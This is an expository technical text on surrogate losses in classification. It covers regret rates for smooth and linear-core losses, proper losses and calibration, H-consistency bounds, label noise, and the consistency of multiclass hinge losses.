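Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) showed that calibrated convex piecewise-linear losses have linear rates, while losses with enough curvature have rates no better than a square root. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, then showed under weaker conditions that the rate is exactly a square root for smooth losses, which most people use for training. The result is also a chapter of Zhong (2025), *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*. Both works state it for H-consistency bounds, which compare a model with the best one in a restricted class, but it also covers the unrestricted case considered here.

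The theorem assumes that φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with φ′(0) < 0 and φ″(0) > 0. For a small θ and a score v near zero, the conditional risk is then approximately

φ(0) + θφ′(0)v + ½φ″(0)v²

The second term falls as v increases and the third rises. The sum is lowest at v = −θφ′(0)/φ″(0), so the best score is proportional to θ. Substituting it gives

ψ(θ) ≈ φ′(0)² θ² / (2φ″(0))

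For logistic loss the slope at zero is −½ and the curvature is ¼, which gives θ²/2 as before.

A square-root rate describes the bound as the regret goes to zero, and it can mislead at realistic values. The smooth hinge loss with α = 10 from the previous section satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but at r = 0.01 its bound is about 0.018, much closer to the hinge loss's 0.01 than to logistic loss's 0.14. The smooth hinge loss has so little curvature at zero that the quadratic approximation holds only for θ of about 0.0001 or less.

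Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, remove the curvature at zero altogether. They take a straight line with slope −1 for scores between −1 and 1 and attach a smooth curve at each end. With exponential curves, the loss is

- 2 − v, for v from −1 to 1
- e^(1 − v), for v above 1
- 2 + e^(−1 − v), for v below −1

The pieces meet with equal heights and equal slopes, so the loss is convex and differentiable everywhere. The linear rate follows from the conditional risk on the straight part, which is 2 − θv when η is above one half. This risk falls by θ, from 2 at v = 0 to 2 − θ at v = 1, so ψ(θ) is at least θ, as for the hinge loss.

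The two theorems are compatible because the first assumes φ″(0) > 0, whereas a linear-core loss has φ″(0) = 0. Smoothness alone does not force a square-root rate. (Mohri and Zhong's introduction blames the slow rate of logistic loss on "vanishing curvature", but their later discussion correctly blames curvature that does not vanish.)

A convex calibrated margin loss φ has a linear rate exactly when it is a straight line on some interval around 0. Only such a loss has several optimal scores at η = ½ and a kink in H there. Zero curvature at 0 alone is not enough. For example, if φ behaves like 1 − v + v⁴/12 near zero, its curvature vanishes at 0, but ψ is proportional to θ^(4/3), and the classification regret shrinks with r^(3/4).

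Unlike the hinge loss, the exponential linear-core loss determines the true probability. The score that minimizes its conditional risk is 1 + ½ log(η/(1 − η)) for η above one half, which is 1.20 for a 60% chance of illness and 2.10 for a 90% chance. Each score beyond the straight part therefore corresponds to a single probability, and all scores within it correspond to a probability of one half. On the probability scale, the loss is boosting loss plus a penalty of 2 for a wrong label. It resembles Bao and Takatsu's example, except that the straight part replaces the jump with a slope that gradient descent can follow. The error in probability still shrinks only with the square root of the regret.

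The straight part also has to be long enough. If it runs from −τ to τ, the exponential version has

ψ(θ) = τθ + 1 − √(1 − θ²)

The linear term dominates only when θ is below about 2τ. With τ = 0.01, a surrogate regret of 0.01 still allows a classification regret of 0.13, almost as much as under plain exponential loss. Mohri and Zhong found the same pattern when they computed both regrets for a biased coin. With τ between 0.1 and 5 the relationship was linear, but with τ = 0.00001 it followed the square-root curve of logistic loss.

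In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) had already constructed convex, smooth losses with linear rates, which they noted many earlier authors had implied was impossible. Mohri and Zhong say that the two-class version of this construction is a special case of their own.

The practical benefit of a loss depends on both how its regret converts to classification regret and how quickly it trains. Standard results for gradient methods bound the surrogate regret remaining after T steps by a multiple of 1/T if the loss is smooth, but only by a multiple of 1/√T for the hinge loss. If training could use the expected loss directly, logistic loss would lose this advantage because its bound on classification regret involves the square root of its surrogate regret, and the classification bounds for both losses would shrink like 1/√T. A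 linear-core loss with logistic curves at its ends keeps the 1/T rate for classification regret.

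## Classifying directly or through probabilities when models and data are limited

Properness and classification calibration both concern a model that can give each patient any report or score. Most models are less flexible, and then a lower loss can go with worse labels. Suppose half the patients have a 60% chance of illness and the other half a 90% chance, and a very rigid model can make only two sets of predictions:

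| Predictor | Report for the 60% group | Report for the 90% group | Squared-loss regret | Classification regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.137 | 0 |

Minimizing squared loss selects A, and would still do so with more data, because A's reports are off by 0.15 and 0, while B's are off by 0.39 and 0.35. But A's report of 0.45 for the first group is on the wrong side of one half, so A labels that group "healthy" and makes more errors than necessary. B labels both groups correctly, even though it ranks them in the wrong order.

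Which predictor is better depends on the threshold. A doctor who treats patients whose probability is above 70% should treat only the second group. Predictor A leads to that decision, while B leads to the wrong decision for everyone. Even at a threshold of one half, the doctor could keep A and lower the cut-off for its predicted probabilities to 0.4, which corrects the labels without retraining.

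Mey and Loog (2021) state in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* that, for a suitable strictly proper loss and link, the model with the lowest expected loss predicts η if and only if the model class contains η. Otherwise, training approaches the model in the class with the lowest regret. Regret is a Bregman divergence that depends on the loss, so two strictly proper losses that select the same model when the class contains η can select different models when it does not.

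When data are limited but the class contains η, the average regret also limits how many reported probabilities can be far off. If the average regret is r, at most a fraction r/ε² of patients can have a report off by more than ε under squared loss, and at most r/(2ε²) under log loss. With r = 0.001, at most 10% of reports are off by more than 0.1 under squared loss, and at most 5% under log loss.

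### Vapnik's argument against the detour

If only the label matters, estimating a probability first may waste data. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, gives the best-known version of this argument. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the inventors of the support vector machine, advises anyone with limited information to "avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". For classification, the argument runs as follows:

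1. The task is to find a rule that makes few errors, using a limited number of cases.
2. One could first estimate how the features are distributed in each class, that is, their probability densities. This is a more general problem, because the densities would also answer many other questions.
3. Estimating densities is hard and generally takes many cases.
4. Finding a good rule often takes only a reasonable number of cases.

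One should therefore look for the rule directly. The third premise rests on the fact that a density is the slope of a cumulative distribution function. Data determine this function well, but a small error in it can mean a large error in its slope, so mathematicians call estimating the density an ill-posed problem.

Vapnik's example has two classes with normally distributed features. The best rule is then a quadratic function of the n features, with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, and computing them requires inverting two estimated covariance matrices. If the two matrices are equal, the best rule is linear and has n parameters to estimate. With 256 features, the quadratic rule has 33,152 coefficients and the linear rule has 256. Vapnik notes that Ronald Fisher recommended the linear rule even when the matrices differ, and that the quadratic rule rarely succeeds in practice when there are many features.

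An article from NEC illustrates the fourth premise with a curve that looks nothing like the true boundary between two classes but predicts almost as well. This can happen if few cases fall between the two curves. Someone who wants the true boundary has to reject the first curve and needs more information to find a better one.

The second premise is the weak point if the alternative is a proper loss. Logistic regression estimates only η(x), which is a much smaller task than estimating the densities of the features. Vapnik even counts fitting a regression function by squared loss as a direct problem, and when the labels are 0 and 1, the regression function is η. Taken literally, the argument therefore doesn't apply to squared loss.

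One can repair the argument by replacing the densities with η, since estimating η is also a more general problem than finding the label. In lecture slides, Vapnik (2020) writes the estimation of η as an integral equation and calls that problem ill-posed too. But ill-posed problems need regularization, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, and support vector machines also use a penalty. Whether estimating η takes more data than finding the label depends on the rates of learning.

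Buja and colleagues accept part of the argument. A proper loss adds up cost-weighted errors over thresholds, so for any class of models,

lowest proper loss of a single model ≥ ∫ (lowest cost-weighted error at c) w(c) dc

The left side uses one model for all doctors, while the right side uses the best model for each doctor's threshold. If the class contains η, then η is best for every doctor and the two sides are equal. Otherwise, the left side can be larger, and Buja and colleagues take this as simple evidence that classification is easier than probability estimation when the model is biased.

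They add a practical reason not to aim at a single threshold. People rarely know the exact costs of the two errors, so a model should do well over a range of thresholds, and a proper loss can put its weight on that range.

### How fast classifiers built from probabilities learn

A plug-in classifier estimates η and then predicts the positive label where the estimate is at least one half. For years its theoretical guarantees looked poor. The usual proof starts from the fact that its classification regret is at most twice the average error |q − η|. If η is a smooth function of d features, with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), this gives a regret of order

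n^(−s/(2s + d))

for n cases. The rate is always slower than n^(−1/2), and it gets much worse as d grows. Classifiers that minimize the number of training errors directly can reach n^(−1/2) whatever the number of features.

Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, call this comparison "not quite legitimate". The first result assumes that η is smooth, and the second assumes that the boundary between the two labels is simple. Neither assumption implies the other. For example, the boundary can be a straight line even if η changes abruptly on either side of it.

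They also found a better proof. An error in the estimate of η changes the label only if it is at least as large as the distance between η and one half. For a small δ, one can therefore divide the patients into two groups:

- If η is within δ of one half, a wrong label has a regret of at most 2δ. Under the Mammen–Tsybakov condition with exponent β, such patients together contribute at most a constant times δ^(1 + β).
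- If η is farther away, a wrong label requires an error larger than δ. For good estimators, the probability of such an error falls exponentially as the data grow.

With the best choice of δ, the regret is of order

n^(−s(1 + β)/(2s + d))

provided that the features have a density that is bounded above and below on a well-shaped region. With two features, s = 4 and β = 1, the exponent is 0.8, compared with 0.4 under the old analysis. With β = 2 it is 1.2, which is faster than 1/n. Direct classifiers cannot reach such a rate under the assumption about the boundary alone, where nothing beats (log n)/n.

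Audibert and Tsybakov conclude that the assumption matters more than the type of procedure. They prove that no classifier can improve on their rates if one can assume only that η is smooth. Vapnik's advice is therefore not a general theorem about plug-in classifiers. But the rates are slow when there are many features. With ten measurements, s = 2 and β = 1, the exponent is 2/7, so halving the regret takes about eleven times as many patients. The results also concern flexible estimators, so they do not apply to a straight-line model that cannot represent η.

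### Tailoring a proper loss to a threshold

With a rigid model, a modeller can still choose which errors in probability matter most. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring: use a proper loss whose weight function is concentrated near the threshold of interest. One convenient choice is the asymmetric version of their family of weights, with w(q) proportional to

q^(a − 1) (1 − q)^(b − 1)

with a/(a + b) equal to the threshold c. For example, a = 6 and b = 14 centre the weight at 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Larger values in the same ratio make the peak narrower, and in the limit the loss becomes cost-weighted error at 0.3.

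The idea comes from David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti, who in 2003 changed the logistic regression algorithm so that cases with estimated probabilities near the threshold counted more. Buja and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a proper loss with a bell-shaped weight function.

Hand and Vinciotti's example has two features, x₁ and x₂, spread evenly over the unit square. The probability η increases with the angle around the origin, from 0 along the x₁ axis to 1 along the x₂ axis. The patients with η = c lie on a ray at an angle of c × 90° to the x₁ axis. Every boundary is therefore a straight line, which a linear model can represent, but no two boundaries are parallel. Logistic regression can only produce parallel boundaries.

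By symmetry, the logistic fit depends only on x₂ − x₁, so all its boundaries are parallel to the diagonal. With unlimited data, its score is about 3.1(x₂ − x₁). At a threshold of 0.3 it goes wrong in both directions:

| Patient (x₁, x₂) | True probability | Logistic regression | Right decision at 0.3 | Decision from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.04) | 0.24 | 0.45 | do not treat | treat |
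| (1, 0.6) | 0.34 | 0.22 | treat | do not treat |

Buja and colleagues recreated the example with 4,000 simulated cases. Log loss gave a boundary at 0.3 that was essentially parallel to the one at 0.5, while a tailored loss gave a boundary at 0.3 that was close to the true line. The tailored model still has parallel boundaries, so it does well at 0.3 by giving up accuracy elsewhere.

They then used real data on diabetes among Pima Indian patients. Removing cases with missing values in three important measurements left 724 patients. They split the data at random 400 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. On half the splits they fitted ordinary logistic regression, and on the other half a linear model with the weight centred at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.95, where a false positive is 19 times as bad as a false negative, tailoring gave a statistically significant improvement. At 0.9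 the improvement was borderline, and at 0.5 the tailored model did slightly worse.

This evidence is modest because it comes from one data set and one model. In a companion study of credit scoring, where the two classes often differ greatly in size, Vinciotti and Hand also report that a local method of this kind beat standard scorecards on real banking data.

Tailoring makes training harder. With the logistic link, losses in this family are convex only if a and b both lie between −1 and 0, which rules out every weight function with a peak. Buja and colleagues argue that the fit can still be stable if the model is less extreme than the truth, with reports too low above the threshold and too high below it. Shrinking all the coefficients except the constant can encourage this. They expect tailoring to bring little benefit for flexible models, which can match η near every threshold at once.

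### Proper losses and frequency calibration

Some users want frequency calibration, meaning that 70% of the patients who are told "70%" are ill. They don't need the best labels or the exact value of η for each patient. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that training a limited class of models on a proper loss does not always ensure this calibration, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, although it is commonly believed to.

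In their example, half the patients are healthy and have test results spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are ill, with results spread evenly between −1 and 3. Everyone below −1 is therefore healthy, everyone above 1 is ill, and between −1 and 1 the chance of illness is 50%. Logistic regression fits one smooth curve to these three levels, and the best curve has a score of about 1.45 times the test result. This curve gives a patient with a result of 0.9 a 79% chance of illness, although only half of such patients are ill.

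The same class of models includes a perfectly calibrated one, which predicts 50% for everybody. The sloping curve has a lower log loss because it distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones much better, and this outweighs its errors in the middle.

The remedy is to measure how much adjusting the reports could lower the expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment based on the report alone would lower the expected loss. If half of the patients told "79%" are ill, replacing 79% with 50% lowers the loss. If the reports match the frequencies, each report already minimizes the expected loss for the patients who receive it, because the loss is proper.

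Real forecasters are only approximately calibrated, so the theorem needs a measure of the error. Let u be any function of the report with values between −1 and 1 and a slope never steeper than 1. The smooth calibration error e is the largest possible average of (y − q)u(q). For squared loss, let the gap be the most that one can gain by changing each report from q to q + u(q), with the new report still between 0 and 1. Then

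e² ≤ gap ≤ 2e

We can prove the lower bound by adding e·u(q) to each report, where u is the function that attains e. This changes the average squared loss by −2e² plus e² times the average of u², so the loss falls by at least e². Clipping the adjusted reports to the range from 0 to 1 can only reduce the loss further. So if no gentle adjustment can reduce the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss, with adjustments to the score instead of the probability.

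Whether a model satisfies the condition depends on its class. A decision tree can adjust the report in each leaf freely, so a tree with the best report in every leaf is calibrated. Logistic regression lacks this freedom because the shape of its curve is fixed. A neural network can approximate such an adjustment with a few extra layers, and Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why well-trained networks are often calibrated. Their explanation is heuristic, because nothing guarantees that training finds the adjustment. The condition also concerns the loss on new cases. If a network has memorized a small training set, adjusting its reports may not reduce its training loss but may greatly reduce its loss on new patients.

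Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, extend the theory to finite data. They bound the smooth calibration error on new cases by the error on the training cases plus a term that grows with the complexity of the model class and shrinks with more data. For log loss, the slope with respect to the score is q − y, which also appears in the calibration error, so an algorithm that reduces these slopes in the right sense also improves calibration on the training data. For boosted trees, they prove that the training calibration error falls as boosting continues. More rounds also make the model more complex, so when to stop matters for calibration as well as accuracy.

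A particular doctor may lose more from miscalibration than the squared loss measures. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) therefore consider the largest gain that adjusting the predictions could bring under any bounded proper loss. No finite sample is enough to estimate this gain if all adjustments are allowed, or even if their slope is limited, although limiting the slope is enough for squared loss alone. The gain can be estimated efficiently if the adjustments must keep the patients in the same order. Isotonic regression then comes close to the best such adjustment for every proper loss at once, so doctors with different thresholds can share one correction.

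### Comparing a classifier with the best in its class

The regret bounds in the previous section compare a classifier with the best of all possible classifiers. If the model is a straight line, a fairer standard may be the best straight line. An H-consistency bound uses this standard, where H stands for the class of models (the hypothesis set) and not for the minimum conditional risk. Write the shortfall of a model as its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss in the class. The bound has the form

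shortfall in error rate + M₀₁ ≤ Γ(shortfall in surrogate loss + M)

where Γ is an increasing function. M and M₀₁ are the minimizability gaps for the surrogate loss and for zero-one loss. Each gap is the lowest expected loss of any single model in the class, minus the average loss one would get by choosing the best model in the class separately for each patient.

A class of models that each give everyone the same report shows how the gaps work. With the 60% and 90% groups, the best constant report under squared loss is 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.1875. Separate reports of 0.6 and 0.9 would lower the average loss to 0.165, so M is 0.0225. For zero-one loss, "ill" is the best label for both groups, so M₀₁ is 0. Squared loss has Γ(r) = 2√r, so the bound on the best constant's shortfall in error rate is 2√0.0225 = 0.30, although the true shortfall is zero.

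The gap therefore limits what the bound guarantees. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that the bound takes a simpler form when the gaps are zero, for example when some model in the class fits perfectly. When the gaps are not zero, a model can reach the lowest surrogate loss in its class without any guarantee of a low error rate.

Mohri and Zhong describe H-consistency bounds as strictly stronger than ordinary consistency, because they cover restricted classes and models that have not reached the minimum. But if the class can give any single patient any score, as a linear model with an unrestricted constant can, then the shortfall plus M equals the ordinary regret, so the bound is just the ordinary regret bound with its terms rearranged. It adds something new when the class limits the scores themselves, for example through a cap on the weights. Zhong derives explicit bounds for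 linear models and for neural networks with one hidden layer.

Some classes have no useful bound. Suppose the class contains only the predictors A and B. A has the lower squared loss in both groups, so its shortfall and M are both zero. B classifies at least as well as A in both groups, so M₀₁ is also zero. But A's error rate is 0.10 higher than B's, so any valid Γ would have to be at least 0.10 at zero.

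A loss can also be better for a particular class of models than the unrestricted theory suggests. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio (2013) in which losses consistent only within a given class did significantly better than one consistent in general. Ben-David and colleagues argued in 2012 that the hinge loss is the best convex loss for linear classifiers, when one compares the error rate with the number of cases that the best linear classifier fails to classify with a given margin. This argument for direct classification doesn't depend on how many cases one has.

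### Random label errors

Limited models also make convex losses vulnerable to wrong labels in the training data. Suppose every patient is ill, but a random 10% of the records say "healthy". There are two measurements, and the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no constant:

| Share of patients | Measurements (x₁, x₂) | Score after training on logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (100, 0) | 2.32 |
| 50% | (1, −1) | −0.16 |
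| 25% | (1, 5) | 0.96 |

Scoring patients by x₁ alone would label everyone correctly. But minimizing the expected logistic loss on the noisy records gives weights of about 0.023 and 0.188, which label half the patients "healthy".

With clean records, w₁ could grow without limit and all the scores would become positive. The noise keeps w₁ small, because if w₁ were 0.1, patients with x₁ = 100 would have a score of 10, and each one with a wrong record would add about 10 to the loss. As a result, x₁ contributes almost nothing to the other patients' scores, and their predicted labels depend on x₂. The patients with x₂ = 5 have more influence on w₂ than the more numerous ones with x₂ = −1.

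This is a version of a construction by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio. In 2010 they studied a broad class of smooth convex margin losses, including the logistic and exponential losses. They proved that for any loss in this class and any rate of random label errors below one half, there are data on which the minimizer gets half the labels wrong, even though a linear classifier gets them all right.

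One reply is to change the loss. If φ(v) + φ(−v) is a constant k, and a random fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the expected loss at a true margin m is

(1 − ρ)φ(m) + ρφ(−m) = ρk + (1 − 2ρ)φ(m)

The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best model in any model class is the same as with clean labels. The sigmoid loss has this property, and so does absolute loss on probabilities. The only convex margin losses that have it are straight lines. Brendan van Rooyen, Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson proposed one of them, 1 − v, in 2015 and called it the unhinged loss. A model trained with this loss and a limit on the size of the weights labels all the patients in the example correctly. But the training uses only the average features of each class, so it can put the boundary in the wrong place even when the labels are clean.

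No smooth strictly proper loss has a constant sum ℓ₁(q) + ℓ₀(q). The slope of this sum is (2q − 1)w(q), which is zero everywhere only if w is zero everywhere except at one half. A smooth loss therefore cannot both identify the probability and be immune to random label errors in every class of models.

In a second reply, Yishay Mansour, Richard Nock and Williamson argued in 2022 that the failure comes from the linear class and that boosting with richer models can avoid it. In the example, a tree that scores each of the three groups separately would give all of them 90%, and every label would be right. In general, random errors change η to (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, which is on the same side of one half as η, so the predicted labels stay the same. Anyone who knows ρ can also recover η.

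If ρ is known, one can also keep the linear model and correct the loss. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to do this by replacing φ(m) with

((1 − ρ)φ(m) − ρφ(−m)) / (1 − 2ρ)

Averaged over the random errors, this loss equals the loss on clean labels. For logistic loss it is φ(m) − ρm/(1 − 2ρ), which is still convex. On a finite sample, however, it can fall without limit if the model fits every recorded label, so it needs a penalty on large weights. All these replies assume that errors occur at random, but doctors are more likely to misdiagnose unclear cases, and such errors can move some patients' probabilities across one half.

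### What experiments show about the choice of loss

Experiments that compare learning methods usually change the model along with the loss. Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005) compared ten methods on eight two-class problems. Neural networks and bagged trees (averages of many trees fitted to resampled data) gave well-calibrated probabilities without correction. Boosted trees and support vector machines gave predictions too close to one half. After correction with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities. For these problems, a method's ability to separate the classes mattered more than whether its raw output was a probability, provided there were enough held-out data for the correction.

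Hui and Belkin (2020) kept the model fixed and changed only the loss. They trained standard neural networks for language, speech and vision tasks with log loss and with squared loss, using settings that other researchers had chosen for log loss. The networks trained with squared loss were at least as accurate on most of the language and speech tasks, while those trained with log loss were slightly more accurate on vision tasks. Both losses identify the probability, so the experiment does not test whether direct classification is better. It does suggest that flexible models can be accurate without the heavy weight that log loss gives to extreme thresholds.

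The history of neural networks also shows that the choice of loss alone does not determine whether a model is well calibrated. According to Błasiok and colleagues, the small networks of 2005 were well calibrated, the much larger image classifiers of around 2017 were not, and more recent image classifiers and language models often are. Both the 2017 classifiers and the more recent models were usually trained on log loss. The 2017 classifiers fitted small data sets almost perfectly, so their low training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. The later models trained on so much data that their training loss was nearly the same as their loss on new data.

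## More than two classes: the whole distribution or the most likely answer

Suppose a patient with a cough has a 40% chance of having influenza, a 30% chance of a cold and a 30% chance of an allergy. The true probabilities form a list, p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and a doctor might want the whole list or only the most likely diagnosis. With three classes, even the most likely diagnosis can be wrong more often than right, which can't happen with two because the likelier class always has a probability of at least one half. Minimizing some losses gives the most likely label for two classes but can fail to do so for three.

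### What a loss can elicit

A property is anything one can compute from a distribution, such as its mean, its most likely class (the mode) or the distribution itself. A loss elicits a property if, for every distribution, the predictions with the lowest expected loss are exactly the values of that property. Strictly proper losses elicit the whole distribution, and zero-one loss elicits the mode.

No loss elicits the variance. If the same report minimizes the expected loss under two distributions, it also does so under any mixture of them, because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the two expected losses. So if a property is elicitable, any mixture of two distributions with the same value must also have that value, a condition that *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) traces to Osband (1985). The variance violates this condition because an outcome that is certainly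 0 and one that is certainly 1 both have a variance of zero, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 1/4.

Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham asked in 2008 which properties a loss can elicit. According to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), researchers in this line of work also used the mixture condition to show that no loss elicits skewness or kurtosis. With finitely many outcomes, the condition is also sufficient for a numerical property that varies continuously and is not constant over any region. A forecaster can still supply the variance indirectly by reporting the means of y and y² under squared loss.

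The condition applies to labels too. An example is the yes-or-no question of whether any diagnosis has a probability of at least one half. The answer is "yes" for a patient who certainly has influenza, for one who certainly has a cold, and for one who certainly has an allergy. The answer is "no" for an equal mixture of the three, which gives each diagnosis a probability of one third. This violates the condition, so no loss on yes-or-no reports elicits the answer.

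### Log loss and squared loss carry over

For a report q = (q₁, …, qₙ), log loss is −log of the probability given to the class that occurred. Squared loss, as in Brier's original score, adds up the squared differences between the report and the outcome over all the classes. Its expected value is

1 − Σ pⱼ² + Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ)²

which is lowest at q = p and nowhere else. For log loss, the regret is Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which is zero only at q = p. Both losses are therefore strictly proper for any number of classes. For the patient with the cough:

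| Report | Expected squared loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.660 | 1.089 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.200 | infinite |

The tangent argument also holds, with H as a curved surface over the set of distributions and tangent planes in place of tangent lines. Williamson and colleagues show that testing properness reduces to the two-class case. Restricting the truth and the report to the straight line between any two distributions gives a two-class loss, and the original loss is proper exactly when every such two-class loss is proper. Under a proper loss, the expected loss therefore never falls as the report moves away from the truth in a straight line.

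Someone who only wants a label can pick the class with the highest reported probability. If the squared-loss regret is r, the true probability of that class is at most √(2r) below that of the most likely class, however many classes there are. This is because a less likely class can only be ranked first if the errors in the two reported probabilities add up to at least the difference between the true ones. With r = 0.01, the error rate is at most 0.14 above the minimum. *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (Tan and Zhang, 2021) derives bounds of this kind for proper losses in general.

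Absolute loss also behaves as it did with two classes. It equals 2(1 − q), where q is the probability reported for the class that occurred, so assigning probability 1 to the most likely class minimizes the expected loss.

### Hinge losses for several classes

The hinge loss has more than one natural extension to several classes, and some of them are not classification-calibrated. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer proposed one in 2001 for support vector machines. Each class gets a score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes by m, the loss is max(0, 1 − m). With two classes, this is the ordinary hinge loss.

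If all three diagnoses have equal scores, the loss for the patient with the cough is 1 whichever diagnosis is correct. If influenza scores 1 higher than the other two, the loss is 0 if the patient has influenza and 2 otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The classifier therefore has a lower expected loss if it does not rank the diagnoses.

No other scores do better than equal ones. Suppose some class with probability p is ahead of the runner-up by m. Its own loss is at least 1 − m, and the loss for every other class is at least 1 + m. The expected loss is therefore at least

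p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 + m) = 1 + (1 − 2p)m

When every class has a probability below one half, this bound is never below 1, and equal scores give an expected loss of exactly 1. The best scores are therefore the same for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so no rule can recover the most likely diagnosis from them. When one class has a probability above one half, the bound falls as m grows, and the best scores put that class ahead of the rest by exactly 1. For a 60% chance of influenza, the expected loss is then 0.8. The problem doesn't arise with two classes because one of them always has a probability of at least one half.

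Jason Weston and Chris Watkins had proposed a different extension in 1998, which sums the hinge losses from comparing the correct class with each of the others. It gives the right answer for the distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) but fails for some others, such as (0.45, 0.40, 0.15).

Yoonkyung Lee, Yi Lin and Grace Wahba published an extension in 2004 that works for every distribution. They require the scores f₁, …, f_K of the K classes to add up to zero, and the loss is the sum of max(0, 1 + fⱼ) over the wrong classes. If no score is below −1, the numbers qⱼ = (1 + fⱼ)/K are non-negative and add up to 1, and the loss is K(1 − qᵢ), where i is the correct class. This is K/2 times the absolute loss, so the best scores are K − 1 for the most likely class and −1 for the others. As with the two-class hinge loss, the best scores are the same whether the most likely class has a probability of 40% or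 90%.

The table below compares the three hinge losses for a patient with probabilities (0.45, 0.40, 0.15). Each cell gives the expected loss and the scores that produce it.

| Loss | All classes tied | First two tied for the lead | First class alone in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crammer–Singer | 1.00 at (0, 0, 0) | 1.15 at (1, 1, 0) | 1.10 at (1, 0, 0) |
| Weston–Watkins | 2.00 at (0, 0, 0) | 1.45 at (1, 1, 0) | 1.55 at (2, 1, 0) |
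| Lee–Lin–Wahba | 2.00 at (0, 0, 0) | 1.73 at (½, ½, −1) | 1.65 at (2, −1, −1) |

The lowest number in each row is the minimum over all scores. Only the Lee–Lin–Wahba loss singles out the most likely class.

### The general condition

Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, give a condition that covers all these losses. Each set of scores gives a list z of losses, one for each class that might be correct. Under the Crammer–Singer loss, equal scores give z = (1, 1, 1), and a lead of 1 for influenza gives (0, 2, 2). The condition applies to these lists and their averages. The loss is calibrated if some rule assigns labels to lists so that, for each p, the expected losses of all lists assigned a wrong label exceed the minimum by at least a fixed positive amount. Tewari and Bartlett prove that calibration is equivalent to consistency, as it was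 for two classes.

If the loss treats all classes alike, the rule can pick the class with the smallest entry in z. In geometric form, the condition then requires that whenever z is optimal for p, every class with the smallest entry in z is a most likely class under p. The Crammer–Singer loss fails this condition because (1, 1, 1) is optimal for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and a cold ties for the smallest entry without being the most likely diagnosis.

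The same requirement must hold after we drop some classes from the lists. Suppose the loss is e^(−f) for the score f of the correct class, and the scores add up to zero. If every class has a positive probability, the best scores rank the classes correctly. But if p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), the expected loss of the scores (n, 2n, −3n) approaches zero as n grows, even though they always rank the second class first. The third score can fall without limit because the third class never occurs.

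Each of these constructions works with any margin loss φ in place of the hinge. Tewari and Bartlett list which combinations are consistent for three or more classes:

| Loss when the correct class has score f | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest φ(f − fⱼ) over the wrong classes (Crammer–Singer) | no | no | no |
| Sum of φ(f − fⱼ) over the wrong classes (Weston–Watkins) | no | yes | yes |
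| Sum of φ(−fⱼ) over the wrong classes, scores adding to zero (Lee–Lin–Wahba) | yes | yes | yes |
| φ(f) alone, scores adding to zero | no | no | no |

Smoothing φ rescues the Weston–Watkins loss but not the Crammer–Singer loss, because taking the largest term creates a kink wherever classes tie.

Passing the two-class slope test does not guarantee consistency, even for the Lee–Lin–Wahba construction. Tewari and Bartlett's counterexample takes φ(t) to be the largest of 1 − 2t, 2 − t and 0, which is convex and has a slope of −1 at zero. When the class probabilities are (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), the best scores are (1, 1, −2), so the first two classes tie even though the first is more likely. The construction is consistent for every convex φ that is differentiable everywhere and has a negative slope at zero.

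### Properness and calibration with many classes

The theorem that equates strict properness with calibration at every threshold extends to several classes. Williamson and colleagues replace the single threshold with a list c of positive numbers that add up to 1, and the correct label is the class with the largest pⱼ/cⱼ. This label minimizes the expected loss when missing class j carries a loss of 1/cⱼ. For example, if missing an allergy is 1.5 times as bad as missing influenza or a cold, the correct label for the patient with the cough is "allergy", since 0.3 × 1.5 is more than 0.4.

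Williamson and colleagues prove that a continuous loss is strictly proper if and only if it is calibrated for every c. The proof follows the two-class one and uses the fact that, for any two different distributions, some c gives them different labels. When the entries of c are all equal, the theorem implies that minimizing a strictly proper loss finds the most likely class.

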